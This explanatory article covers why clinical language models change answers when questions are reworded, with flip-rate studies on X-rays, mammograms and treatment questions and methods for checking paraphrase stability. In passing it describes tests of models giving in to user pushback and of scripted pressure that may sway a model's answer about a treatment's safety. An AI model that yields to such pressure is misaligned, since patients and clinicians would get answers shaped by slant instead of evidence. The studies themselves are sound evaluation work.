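# How a clinical AI should respond when rephrasing a question changes its answer

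## Why the same clinical question can get different answers

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as tools that read medical images or answer clinicians' questions. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about healthcare in January. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking it about health and wellness in June 2026. People word their questions very differently, and the wording can change the answer even when the medical facts are the same.

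*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a test set of reworded questions about chest X-rays, gives a hypothetical example in which a model sees the same image twice. It answers no when the question asks about a pneumothorax, but yes when the question uses the words "collapsed lung" instead. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, so that the lung collapses, and "collapsed lung" is its everyday name. In the closest case in the paper's records, Google's medical model MedGemma 4B did the reverse, answering yes when asked about a pneumothorax and no when asked about "radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung". A wrong no can lead doctors to send home a patient who needs a chest drain, and a wrong yes can lead them to treat a condition the patient doesn't have.

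### How a model gets to an answer

A model does not look its answer up. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words; Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude, that company's model. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the program then draws one token at random, with the probabilities as weights. It adds that token to the text and starts over, until the answer is complete. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, describe the step as a weighted random choice, which a setting called the temperature controls. In symbols, the probability of token *i* is

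$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token *i* and $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature evens the probabilities out, and a low one piles them onto the top-scoring token. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the X-ray question. Suppose that only the tokens "No" and "Yes" matter. When the question says "pneumothorax", "No" scores 0.4 higher than "Yes"; when it says "collapsed lung", "No" scores 0.4 lower. The probability that the model answers "No" is then:

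| Wording | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pneumothorax" | 55% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| "collapsed lung" | 45% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The two wordings are not far apart in their scores. At temperature 0 they nevertheless give opposite answers every time.

Most answers are longer than one word, and the tokens sampled early influence the later ones. Once "No" is in the text, the tokens that follow will mostly explain why there is no pneumothorax. Many current models also write out reasoning first, which can put hundreds of sampled tokens before the yes or no. In that case an engineer can't read off a single number for "yes", because the probability of a yes is the total probability of all the texts that end in one. The practical way to estimate it is to run the question many times and count the yeses.

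The scores depend on everything in the model's context window, the text it can refer back to while it writes. This includes the question, earlier messages, any instructions from the developer and any attached documents. Replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung" changes the input to the model's calculation, and nothing in the calculation guarantees that two sentences with the same meaning will produce the same scores. To the extent that the scores match, they do so because of training, which doesn't reliably produce a match for every pair of sentences.

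### Chance and wording

An answer can change because the random draw came out differently or because the wording changed the scores, and comparing two answers gives little indication of which happened. In the example at temperature 1, someone who asks the "pneumothorax" question twice gets different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Someone who asks it once in each wording gets different answers 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The wording has a real effect here, but it adds only 4 percentage points to the disagreement that random sampling already produces.

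Researchers account for chance in two ways. One is to measure a repeat baseline, which is how often the answers differ when the identical question is asked again. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew two answers to the same question about a treatment and compared their rate of agreement with the rate for answers to differently slanted questions. The other way is to remove chance by setting the temperature to 0. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran MedGemma this way, so random sampling can't explain why it answered yes to "pneumothorax" and no to "collapsed lung".

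Some variation remains even at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, 0.1 plus 10²⁰, minus 10²⁰, comes out as 0, while 0.1 plus the difference of the two large numbers comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the remaining variation to this effect. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The company's engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City". Rounding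 errors this small can change the output only where two tokens are almost equally likely. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate timing test, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

A hospital that runs its own model can make that trade, but a customer of a commercial service often cannot. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can return an error. The programming site Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface accepts only a temperature of 1.0 for every model newer than Claude Opus 4.6. A tester cannot remove chance from such a model and has to measure it by repeating the question.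 Where chance can be removed, the wording still affects the answer, and that effect is as repeatable as the model's other behavior at temperature 0.

### Rewordings, flips and errors

A rewording is any change to how a question is put that keeps the stated clinical facts the same. A paraphrase is a rewording that means the same as the original, so each version implies the other. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied this test strictly, keeping a candidate paraphrase only if a second language model judged that it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original on every possible chest X-ray.

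The pneumothorax example shows that the test can be hard to apply. *PSF-Med* includes a pair of questions that treats "lung collapse" as another way of saying atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. Atelectasis is a different finding from pneumothorax, but "collapsed lung" can mean either one. If the X-ray shows atelectasis and no pneumothorax, a model that answers no when asked about pneumothorax and yes when asked about a collapsed lung may be right both times. This is ambiguity, where a question has more than one reasonable reading and the readings have different answers. Instability is when the answer varies although the meaning is fixed.

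A reframing keeps the facts but changes the slant of the question or what it presupposes. Yun and colleagues built pairs such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?", where X is a treatment and Y is a condition. Consistent answers to these two questions should have opposite wording, since "yes, it is safe" agrees with "no, it is not dangerous". An answer therefore flips only if its clinical content changes when the question is reworded. Yun and colleagues compared what each answer implied about the direction of the evidence: whether the outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or uncertain. By the same standard, answering "Queens, New York" to one wording and "New York City" to another would not count as a flip.

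A model is stable on a question if rewording does not flip its answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model can be completely stable without being accurate, as a small made-up test shows. Two models each assess the same four X-rays, with the question about each X-ray worded two ways. The first two X-rays show a pneumothorax.

| X-ray | Correct answer | Model A, both wordings | Model B, first wording | Model B, second wording |
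|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No |

Model A never flips, but it misses every pneumothorax and would do the same without the image. Model B flips on two of four X-rays but gets three of four right with either wording, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the wording made no difference. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports this pattern in models that read pathology slides, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) notes that models fail on a paraphrase after getting the original right, and vice versa. An answer that stays the same when the question is repeated can also be wrong. Pinhanez and colleagues label a model "SURE" of an answer when it gives that answer at least nine times in ten, and add that "being SURE does not mean being correct".

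A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This is another separate property. If Model B gave 75% confidence to each of its eight answers, it would be perfectly calibrated on this test, because six of the eight are right, but it would still change its answer on half the X-rays. If Model A gave 95% confidence to each of its answers, it would be stable but badly calibrated.

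### One wording at a time

In a single exchange, the model computes its answer from one wording of the question, so the answer doesn't show how the model would have responded to other wordings. The model's internal probabilities don't reliably show this either. A 60% probability of "No" suggests a close call, but it doesn't reveal whether another phrasing would give 65% or 40%. A model could even put 99% on "No" for one wording and 99% on "Yes" for another, and neither run alone would show the inconsistency.

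Asking the model whether it would have answered differently may not help, because it generates that reply the same way it generated the original answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they then did, in nine tests of behaviours such as giving in to a user's pushback. The predictions were weak and mostly reflected "a theory of AI assistants in general". The tests did not cover reworded medical questions, so this evidence is indirect, but it gives no reason to expect better predictions there.

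A flip can therefore be detected only if the question is asked again, for example by a developer testing the model before release, or by software around the model that sends the question in several wordings and compares the answers. The distinction between the model and the whole system matters because the system can hold information about instability that no single run of the model has. Without such a check, a patient who types "collapsed lung" at home and a nurse who types "pneumothorax" on the ward can get opposite answers about the same X-ray without either of them knowing.

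The exception is a user who rephrases within one conversation. The first question and answer are still in the context window when the model produces its second answer, so it could detect a contradiction. But the second answer isn't independent, because the input includes the first answer and any pressure the user has added. Yun and colleagues scripted such a conversation. The user starts with "How effective is X for Y?", mentions a friend's good experience and positive testimonials online, then asks "that's safe right?", and finally thanks the model for recommending the treatment, whether or not it did. If the answer has changed by the end, the slanted wording, the friend's experience and the model's own earlier answers could each have contributed.

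### The possible responses

Suppose that a system has put the X-ray question in five wordings and has four answers of "no" and one of "yes". It has several options:

- It can answer with the most common result, "no", and leave the odd one out unmentioned.
- It can ask a question back, for instance whether the user means air around the lung or a part of the lung that has lost its air.
- It can hedge, which is to give an answer together with a statement that the answer is uncertain.
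- It can make an instability report, telling the user that its answer changed with the wording, and how.
- It can hand over, leaving the question unanswered and passing it to a clinician or pharmacist (for an X-ray, presumably a radiologist).
- It can abstain, and simply not answer the question asked.

Developers already have some of these goals. OpenAI lists asking for relevant context, explaining uncertainty and recognising when someone may need urgent care among the things its health models should do well. A model can do all of these after a single pass, for example because the film is blurred or the user has left out the patient's age. To give the most common result or report instability, however, the system must first collect several answers and compare them.

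## How often rewording changes a clinical answer

Published estimates of how often rewording a medical question changes a model's answer range from 0% to 67%. The range is wide partly because models differ, and partly because some researchers changed a single word while others changed the question's slant, tone or spelling. Some also counted one change per question if any of several rewordings altered the answer, while others counted each rewording separately. Only a few studies measured how often the answer changes when the question is repeated word for word. Most of the tests used small open models or models that newer versions have replaced.

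### Positive and negative questions about a treatment

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of slant under conditions that should have kept it small. They turned 368 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of clinical trials, into 6,614 pairs of questions such as "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" and "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" They supplied the same trial abstracts, about five per review, with both questions in a pair, so both answers were based on the same evidence. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six open models ranging from 4 billion to 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

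When a model answered the same positive question twice, its two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time. When it answered the positive question once and the negative question once, they agreed 72.0% of the time. These averages include some scripted conversations, where the gap was wider. For single questions alone, the figures are 75.4% and 72.4%.

Answers disagreed in 28.0% of pairs that compared a positive framing with a negative one, and in 23.8% of pairs that repeated the same wording. With this many pairs, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but repetition alone produces 85% as much disagreement as reframing does. A patient who asks again in a more worried way is therefore only slightly more likely to get a different answer than one who repeats the question word for word.

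Scoring errors may account for some of the 23.8%. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the direction of each answer, and it could give different labels to two answers that both describe weak evidence, marking one "same" and the other "uncertain". On a harder test of the same kind, it chose the right category 67% of the time, and the researchers did not systematically check its labels against human judgments. These errors affect both conditions, so they cast more doubt on the absolute rates than on the gap between them.

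Models also change their answers at similar rates when asked the same cancer-care question again. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, researchers gave four models the same 107 cases of liver, pancreas and bile-duct cancer four times each. On average, the later treatment recommendations differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. Older results vary even more. A review, *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers stayed fully consistent across repeats, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet never changed its answer. A tester who reworded the 107 cancer cases once and counted changed answers could have reported a flip rate of 13% to 30%, depending on the model, even if the wording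 had no effect.

A second reason to read the 4-point gap cautiously is that the negative question is not a strict paraphrase of the positive one. "Are there scientific studies showing X is good for Y?" and "Are there scientific studies showing X is harmful for Y?" can both deserve a yes, because a treatment can relieve a condition and also cause side effects. A treatment can also be neither a good choice nor a bad one. "How ineffective is X for Y?" presupposes that X works poorly, while "How effective is X for Y?" doesn't presuppose this. Scoring the direction of the evidence removes much of this problem, but a model asked about harm may reasonably use its 150 words to discuss harm, leaving the scorer little information about benefit.

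Plain language made no detectable difference. The researchers reworded two of the question types at roughly a fifth-grade reading level, so that "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "womb cancer". With negative framing, agreement fell from 75.5% to 71.9% for the plain versions and from 76.1% to 71.5% for the technical ones. Supplying the abstracts may partly explain why the results were so similar. A system that searches for its own documents could find different ones for "womb cancer" than for "uterine carcinosarcoma", which this experiment could not detect.

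### Checked paraphrases of chest X-ray questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan held rewordings to a stricter standard. They started with 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from Boston, Valencia and Hanoi, and had GPT-4 write five or six paraphrases of each question. GPT-5-mini then removed any paraphrase it judged could have a different answer from the original question on some X-ray, which left 92,856. Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 42 of 500 sampled pairs, or about 8%, and some of the flip rates the researchers measured are no larger than that.

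Across nine models, flip rates ran from 3% to 37%. The lowest rate came from a version of MedGemma 4B that the researchers had trained further, and the highest from RadFM, an open radiology model from 2023. Google's original MedGemma 4B flipped on 6.7% of the Boston set and about 13% of the other two. The researchers tested two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only on the 500 hardest questions, chosen because many models flipped on them. GPT-5-mini flipped on 19.3% of the Boston questions it was given and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.8%, but those rates are a poor guide to how the two models would do on ordinary questions.

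It is unclear whether the percentages are rates per question or per paraphrase. The paper defines a flip rate as the share of questions on which at least one paraphrase changes the answer, but the caption of its results table describes the figures as rates per paraphrase. The difference can be large. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of flipping the answer, a question with three paraphrases would flip 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The actual figure would be lower because some questions are more sensitive to rewording than others, so flips cluster. The researchers also excluded the 3.2% to 8.7% of responses that they could not read as yes or no, including hedges such as "possibly". A change from "no" to "possibly" therefore didn't count as a flip, though a clinician might well act on it.

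The kind of rewording mattered more than the choice between most of the models:

| What changed | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | "pneumothorax" becomes "collapsed lung" | 6–8% |
| Sentence structure | The clauses come in a different order | 10–15% |
| How the question asks about presence or absence | "Is there X?" becomes "Is there any sign of X?" | 25–35% |

Swapping "pneumothorax" for "collapsed lung" belongs to the group of rewordings with the fewest flips. The "negation-adjacent" group has the most. The researchers moved questions with reversed meanings, such as "Is X absent?", to a separate set. But "any sign of" is arguably a weaker standard than "is there". A radiologist looking at a doubtful film could answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Is there any sign of a pneumothorax?" GPT-5-mini accepted such pairs as equivalent. If a specialist would not,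 part of the 25–35% is due to ambiguity rather than instability.

Models differ even more on written medical questions. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) covers nine open models and four question sets. Paraphrasing changed essentially none of the answers from two models, between 3% and 23% of the answers from six others, and 67% of the answers from the remaining one. Answers also seem to be less stable on harder questions. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), most of the small models were less stable on MedQA, the harder of two question sets. For many of the small models, confidence changed little even when the answer changed.

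### Many changed answers, almost the same accuracy

In real tests, as in the made-up test of four X-rays, answers can flip while accuracy stays almost unchanged. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters classify screening mammograms. In separate tasks, the models rated breast density from A to D and assigned a BI-RADS category, a number from 0 to 6 that helps decide whether a woman returns to routine screening or has a biopsy. The rewording replaced specialist terms with neutral ones, such as "mammogram" with "image". The models ran at temperature 0, so their answers did not vary through random sampling. Depending on the model, the new wording changed 5% to 22% of the BI-RADS answers and 3% to 38% of the density answers. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.4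 percentage points to a gain of 1.8.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* reports similar results for four open systems that answered multiple-choice questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers, but the researchers could not distinguish the change in accuracy from zero for any of the systems. Adding a framing sentence or a line giving the model a persona brought the share of changed answers to 25%.

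An invented count shows how both results can hold. A model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, first in the original wording and then in a new one:

| Original wording | New wording | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 52 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 7 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 5 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 28 |

The model gets 60 questions right before the rewording and 59 after it, so accuracy drops by one point. But 20 answers have changed (8 + 7 + 5). In general,

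$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{R \to W} + n_{W \to R} + n_{W \to W'}}{N}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{n_{W \to R} - n_{R \to W}}{N}$$

where $n_{R \to W}$ is the number of right answers that became wrong, $n_{W \to R}$ the number of wrong answers that became right, $n_{W \to W'}$ the number of wrong answers that became a different wrong answer, and $N$ the number of questions. Flips in opposite directions add up in the first formula and cancel in the second. Flips between two wrong answers don't enter the second at all. With yes-or-no questions there is only one wrong answer, so that term is zero.

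In the mammography results, rewording corrected about as many of InternVL3's answers as it made wrong, so accuracy barely changed. The corrections don't help the patients for whom a right answer became wrong. On BI-RADS, 88 right answers became wrong and 89 wrong answers became right, and accuracy stayed at 8.3%. On density, 675 right answers became wrong and 731 wrong answers became right. Accuracy rose only from 44.1% to 45.4%, although 37.6% of the answers changed.

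Models with the same flip rate can lose different amounts of accuracy when their flips from right to wrong outnumber those from wrong to right. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their answers under one type of prompt change. Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8, because more of GPT-4.1-Nano's flips changed a right answer.

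The mammography models performed poorly, so their flip rates are limited evidence about a system that a hospital might buy. No model was right more than 42.4% of the time, while always choosing the most common BI-RADS category would have been right 59.4% of the time. A model that is mostly guessing can easily change its answer when a question is reworded. Some of the instability also comes from the multiple-choice format. When Nam and colleagues kept the question the same but shuffled the answer options and added a few fillers, 40% to 99% of the answers changed.

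### Typing errors, missing words and tone

Real questions contain mistakes that a careful paraphrase would not introduce. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of typing errors, words replaced by others that sound alike ("heel" for "heal") and deleted words. They ran a GPT model, a Llama model and an older medical language model, BlueBERT, on three tasks: recognising the emotion in a tweet, sorting medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about a patient's notes. Deleting words lowered performance the most. Across all three kinds of mistake, performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 test settings (56%), but it fell by more than half in 15.

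The researchers measured average performance, not how many individual answers changed, so the cancelling described above could hide many changed answers. In one of their examples, a model classified an abstract on gallbladder cancer under tumours, but the answer key had it under digestive diseases. When the researchers garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the answer in the key, which improved its score.

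Deleting a word can also remove a clinical fact, which changes the question itself, so a different answer may be correct. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* found that removing a fact changed at least a third of answers for every model, including the two whose answers had stayed essentially the same under paraphrasing. A patient who forgets to mention something may therefore affect the answer more than one who phrases it oddly.

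Changing a prompt's tone or urgency can change the action a model recommends, even when the clinical facts stay the same. In *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) tested three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters on six invented emergencies, each presented in three stages, such as a pneumonia that progresses to sepsis. Harada compared a neutral prompt with 20 variants that changed things like politeness, punctuation, urgency and the intended audience. By the last stage, the variants had changed the model's top-ranked action in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and its general instructions. In every combination of model and instructions, the recommended actions changed more than the diagnoses did. In one combination, a marker of politeness had the largest effect of any variant.

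These rates probably overestimate the effect of tone. Harada did not subtract a repeat baseline, although the models sampled at a low temperature. Some variants included an instruction about how much risk to accept, which should affect the plan. The ranking also exaggerates some differences. A patient in shock may need oxygen, antibiotics and an intensive care bed all at once, so a new item at the top of the list doesn't necessarily mean different treatment.

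*The Medium is the Message*, a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, reported a lower figure. As Yun and colleagues summarise it, changes in tone, sentence structure and demographic details shifted treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average. Demographic details are a borderline case, since a patient's sex or age can be clinically relevant. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) offers one way to judge such shifts, by comparing how models and clinicians respond to the same text after changes in gender, style and format.

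### Newer and larger models

Few clinical tests of rewording have used leading models, and the most careful one found very little effect. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 dilemmas with two defensible options each. In one, the choice is whether to continue intensive care or move to comfort care for a premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain. Twenty-five physicians answered all 50 dilemmas, and on 24 of the dilemmas neither option got more than 70% of the votes.

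The researchers then reworded ethically important phrases, such as the patient's stated wishes, changing between 20% and 100% of the words in a phrase. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each version ten times at temperature 1. When the text was identical, 3% of the answers differed from the model's usual choice. With paraphrases, the average rate stayed below 9% however many words changed, and was not statistically distinguishable from the rate for identical text. The rate rose sharply when the researchers reversed the content, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B, which shows that the models responded to the patient's preference and hardly at all to its wording.

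This test was easier than most because the researchers reworded only one phrase of each case at a time and gave the models only two options. GPT-5.2's results suggest that the format may matter. It gave the same answer at least nine times in ten on 80% of these dilemmas, yet in the study of liver, pancreas and bile-duct cancers its recommendations differed from its first answer 22.7% of the time. The cases also differed, which may explain part of that contrast. The gap between 3% and 9% could also reflect a small effect of wording that the test could not confirm.

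In July 2026 the researchers repeated the original 50 cases, without paraphrases, on GPT-5.6 Sol. It reached nine in ten on 46 of them. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on 6 of the 50, so answers can change when a hospital upgrades its model, even if every user keeps the same wording.

For the models released since then, the nearest evidence comes from outside medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best models, versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4, answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They passed an average of 86% of families when a pass required getting all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers.

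If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because failures are concentrated in particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models tested, got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so repeating a question almost never changed whether the model got it right. It still failed 7.6% of the families, each of which contains four variants of a question. Among the top twelve models, most families with any failure had failures on only one variant.

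The variants are not paraphrases, so that is not quite the same as a flip after a rewording. They can have different names, pictures and correct answers, and some are harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for a random set of easy questions. The difference between text and images is probably the most relevant finding for radiology. The top nine models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only families and 64% to 89% of those that included an image.

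## Checking whether an answer depends on the wording

A published flip rate describes a whole set of questions. A careful check of one particular answer has five steps:

1. Write several rewordings of the question.
2. Confirm that each one keeps the meaning.
3. Put each wording to the model several times, in separate conversations.
4. Group the answers by clinical meaning.
5. Measure how widely the answers spread, and how much of the spread comes from the wording.

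Take an invented case. A 67-year-old takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has a painful knee. The usual advice is to avoid ibuprofen, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. A system asks about this in five wordings, four times each, and gets 15 answers of "avoid" and 5 of "fine":

| | Wording | "Avoid" | "Fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May a 67-year-old on apixaban take ibuprofen for knee pain? | 4 | 0 |
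| 2 | Can a 67-year-old who takes apixaban use ibuprofen for a painful knee? | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | For knee pain, is ibuprofen an option for a 67-year-old taking apixaban? | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | A 67-year-old on apixaban has knee pain. It's fine to take ibuprofen, right? | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Knee pain, age 67, on apixaban. Ibuprofen OK? | 3 | 1 |

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

A language model can write rewordings in seconds, but some of them will change the question. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* used GPT-4o-mini to write ten variants of each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions. Each variant made a different kind of change, such as spelling out an abbreviation or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. The instructions forbade changes to numbers, negation, timing, side of the body, severity, drugs or doses. The program also requested a new variant whenever one was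 almost identical to the original, because near-copies would make a model look stable without testing it.

A common way to check rewordings automatically is to measure text similarity. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how close the two lists are. This works badly for clinical text. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar because they share a topic and differ by only one word, but that word reverses the finding. Similarity scores can also miss a change in timing or severity.

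Entailment is a stricter test. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A statement and its paraphrase must each entail the other. "She takes apixaban" entails "she takes a blood thinner", but the reverse doesn't hold, because she could be taking warfarin. The test therefore rejects a rewording that loses detail by replacing "apixaban" with "a blood thinner".

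Small models can be trained to estimate the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers ran three such models and kept a variant only if at least two of them assigned a probability of 85% or more to entailment in both directions and a low probability to contradiction. Of the 2,000 variants, 1,776 passed. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed those, and 1,761 remained.

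The clinician agreed with the entailment models on 98% to 99% of the rewordings they accepted, so the filter seems to admit few bad ones. The clinician did not review the 224 variants the filter removed, so it may also have discarded good ones. If many of those were sound but unusual phrasings, the final set is easier than the questions real users ask.

Entailment holds between statements, so testing for it works better on the description of the patient than on the question at the end. Wording 4 includes the claim that ibuprofen is fine, which the others don't, so a strict test for entailment in both directions would probably reject it. But patients do ask questions this way, and a tester can keep Wording 4 in the check as long as they label it a reframing. Whether a leading question can justify a different answer is a separate issue.

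Checking by hand can also miss changes that matter. In *When to Trust the Answer* (2025), Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues reworded 35 questions about images from surgical videos and confirmed by hand that each kept its clinical intent. In one of their examples, "What organ is being operated?" became a question about which "specific abdominal organ" surgeons were operating on in a "robotic-assisted procedure". Both additions fit the kidney operations in the videos, so the correct answer stays the same. But a model could now answer differently because it has more information, and the test would count this as an effect of phrasing.

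Other researchers avoid judging meaning directly. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares a model's answers only on cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewording. On those cases, an uncertain tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.0% to 86.6% when the question was whether the patient needed a visit. Collecting clinicians' verdicts works well for a test set but is far too slow for a live question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question intact and put a neutral sentence in front of it. For instance, they remark that an artist might release an EP in any year, then ask which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. A neutral sentence is harder to write in medicine, where "Many people take blood thinners" could be read as reassurance.

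A tester who can run only a few rewordings should include the kinds most likely to change the answer. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, changing how the question was posed was consistently among the most disruptive rewordings, and switching from clinical to everyday language also changed many answers on the harder question set. Altering abbreviations or switching from active to passive voice generally changed fewer answers.

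### Asking each wording several times

Repeating each wording shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance, and that share varies greatly between tasks. Chance accounted for most of the disagreement in Yun and colleagues' questions about treatments. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which covers models that score a robot's progress on a task, found that wording affected scores more than chance did. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.09 when the researchers repeated an instruction and 0.52 when they paraphrased it.

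*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) falls in between. On one logic task, GPT-5 gave the same answer 93.7% of the time when the prompt was identical and 85.7% of the time when it was equivalent but presented differently. Repetition therefore accounts for a little under half of the disagreement. *JudgeSense* (2026) also subtracts the disagreement due to repetition, for 25 models that grade other models' text, and finds that rewording reduced agreement in almost every case. None of these three tests is medical, but they show that a tester can't assume answers to repeated prompts will vary as much on one task as on another.

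Testers need to repeat the other wordings as well as the original. In the ibuprofen example, wording 1 produced "avoid" four times out of four, so a tester who repeated only that one would put the repeat baseline at zero. Five of the 16 answers to the other wordings were "fine", and the tester would attribute all of that 31% disagreement to wording, even though wordings 3 and 5 each produced mixed answers when repeated unchanged.

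Four repeats is also a small sample. A model that answers "fine" a quarter of the time will give four "avoid" answers in a row 32% of the time (0.75⁴), so wordings 1 and 2 may be no more stable than 3 and 5. It would give ten in a row only 6% of the time. Carlini and colleagues drew 20 answers per question, and Wu and colleagues drew 30 with the added sentences and 30 without.

### Grouping the answers by clinical meaning

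Written answers rarely match word for word, even when they give the same advice, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured the spread of meanings in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their program draws ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread in bits. Entropy is 0 if all the answers fall into one group, 1 if they divide evenly between two groups and 2 if they divide evenly among four. One version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. A simpler version just counts answers, so it also works with commercial services that hide the probabilities, and it performed about as well.

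When the researchers asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. These answers belong in different groups because they mean different things, even though they differ by only one letter. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", belong in one group.

Grouping diagnosis names by clinical category can change how much a model's answers appear to vary. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) sent the same query to a model 500 times. In a setup that rephrased the query before answering it, Claude Opus 4.8 returned 11 different diagnosis names for a patient with a viral sore throat. Counting each name as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.09 bits, slightly more than the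 2 bits for an even split among four diagnoses. The entropy fell to 0 after grouping because all 11 names belonged to one clinical category. For a patient with heart disease, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 17 names, and 0.93 bits remained after grouping, so some of the variation was clinical. The researchers repeated only two diagnosis queries in this way, and no independent clinician checked the categories.

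How broadly to group answers depends on the decision at hand. A category as broad as "throat infection" would combine an illness that needs antibiotics with one that doesn't. Groups that are too narrow make a model look less stable than it is. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a British television service launched, where the program put the answers 1998 and 1 October 1998 in separate groups. It might also separate "avoid ibuprofen" from "avoid ibuprofen and take paracetamol instead", because the second answer is more detailed.

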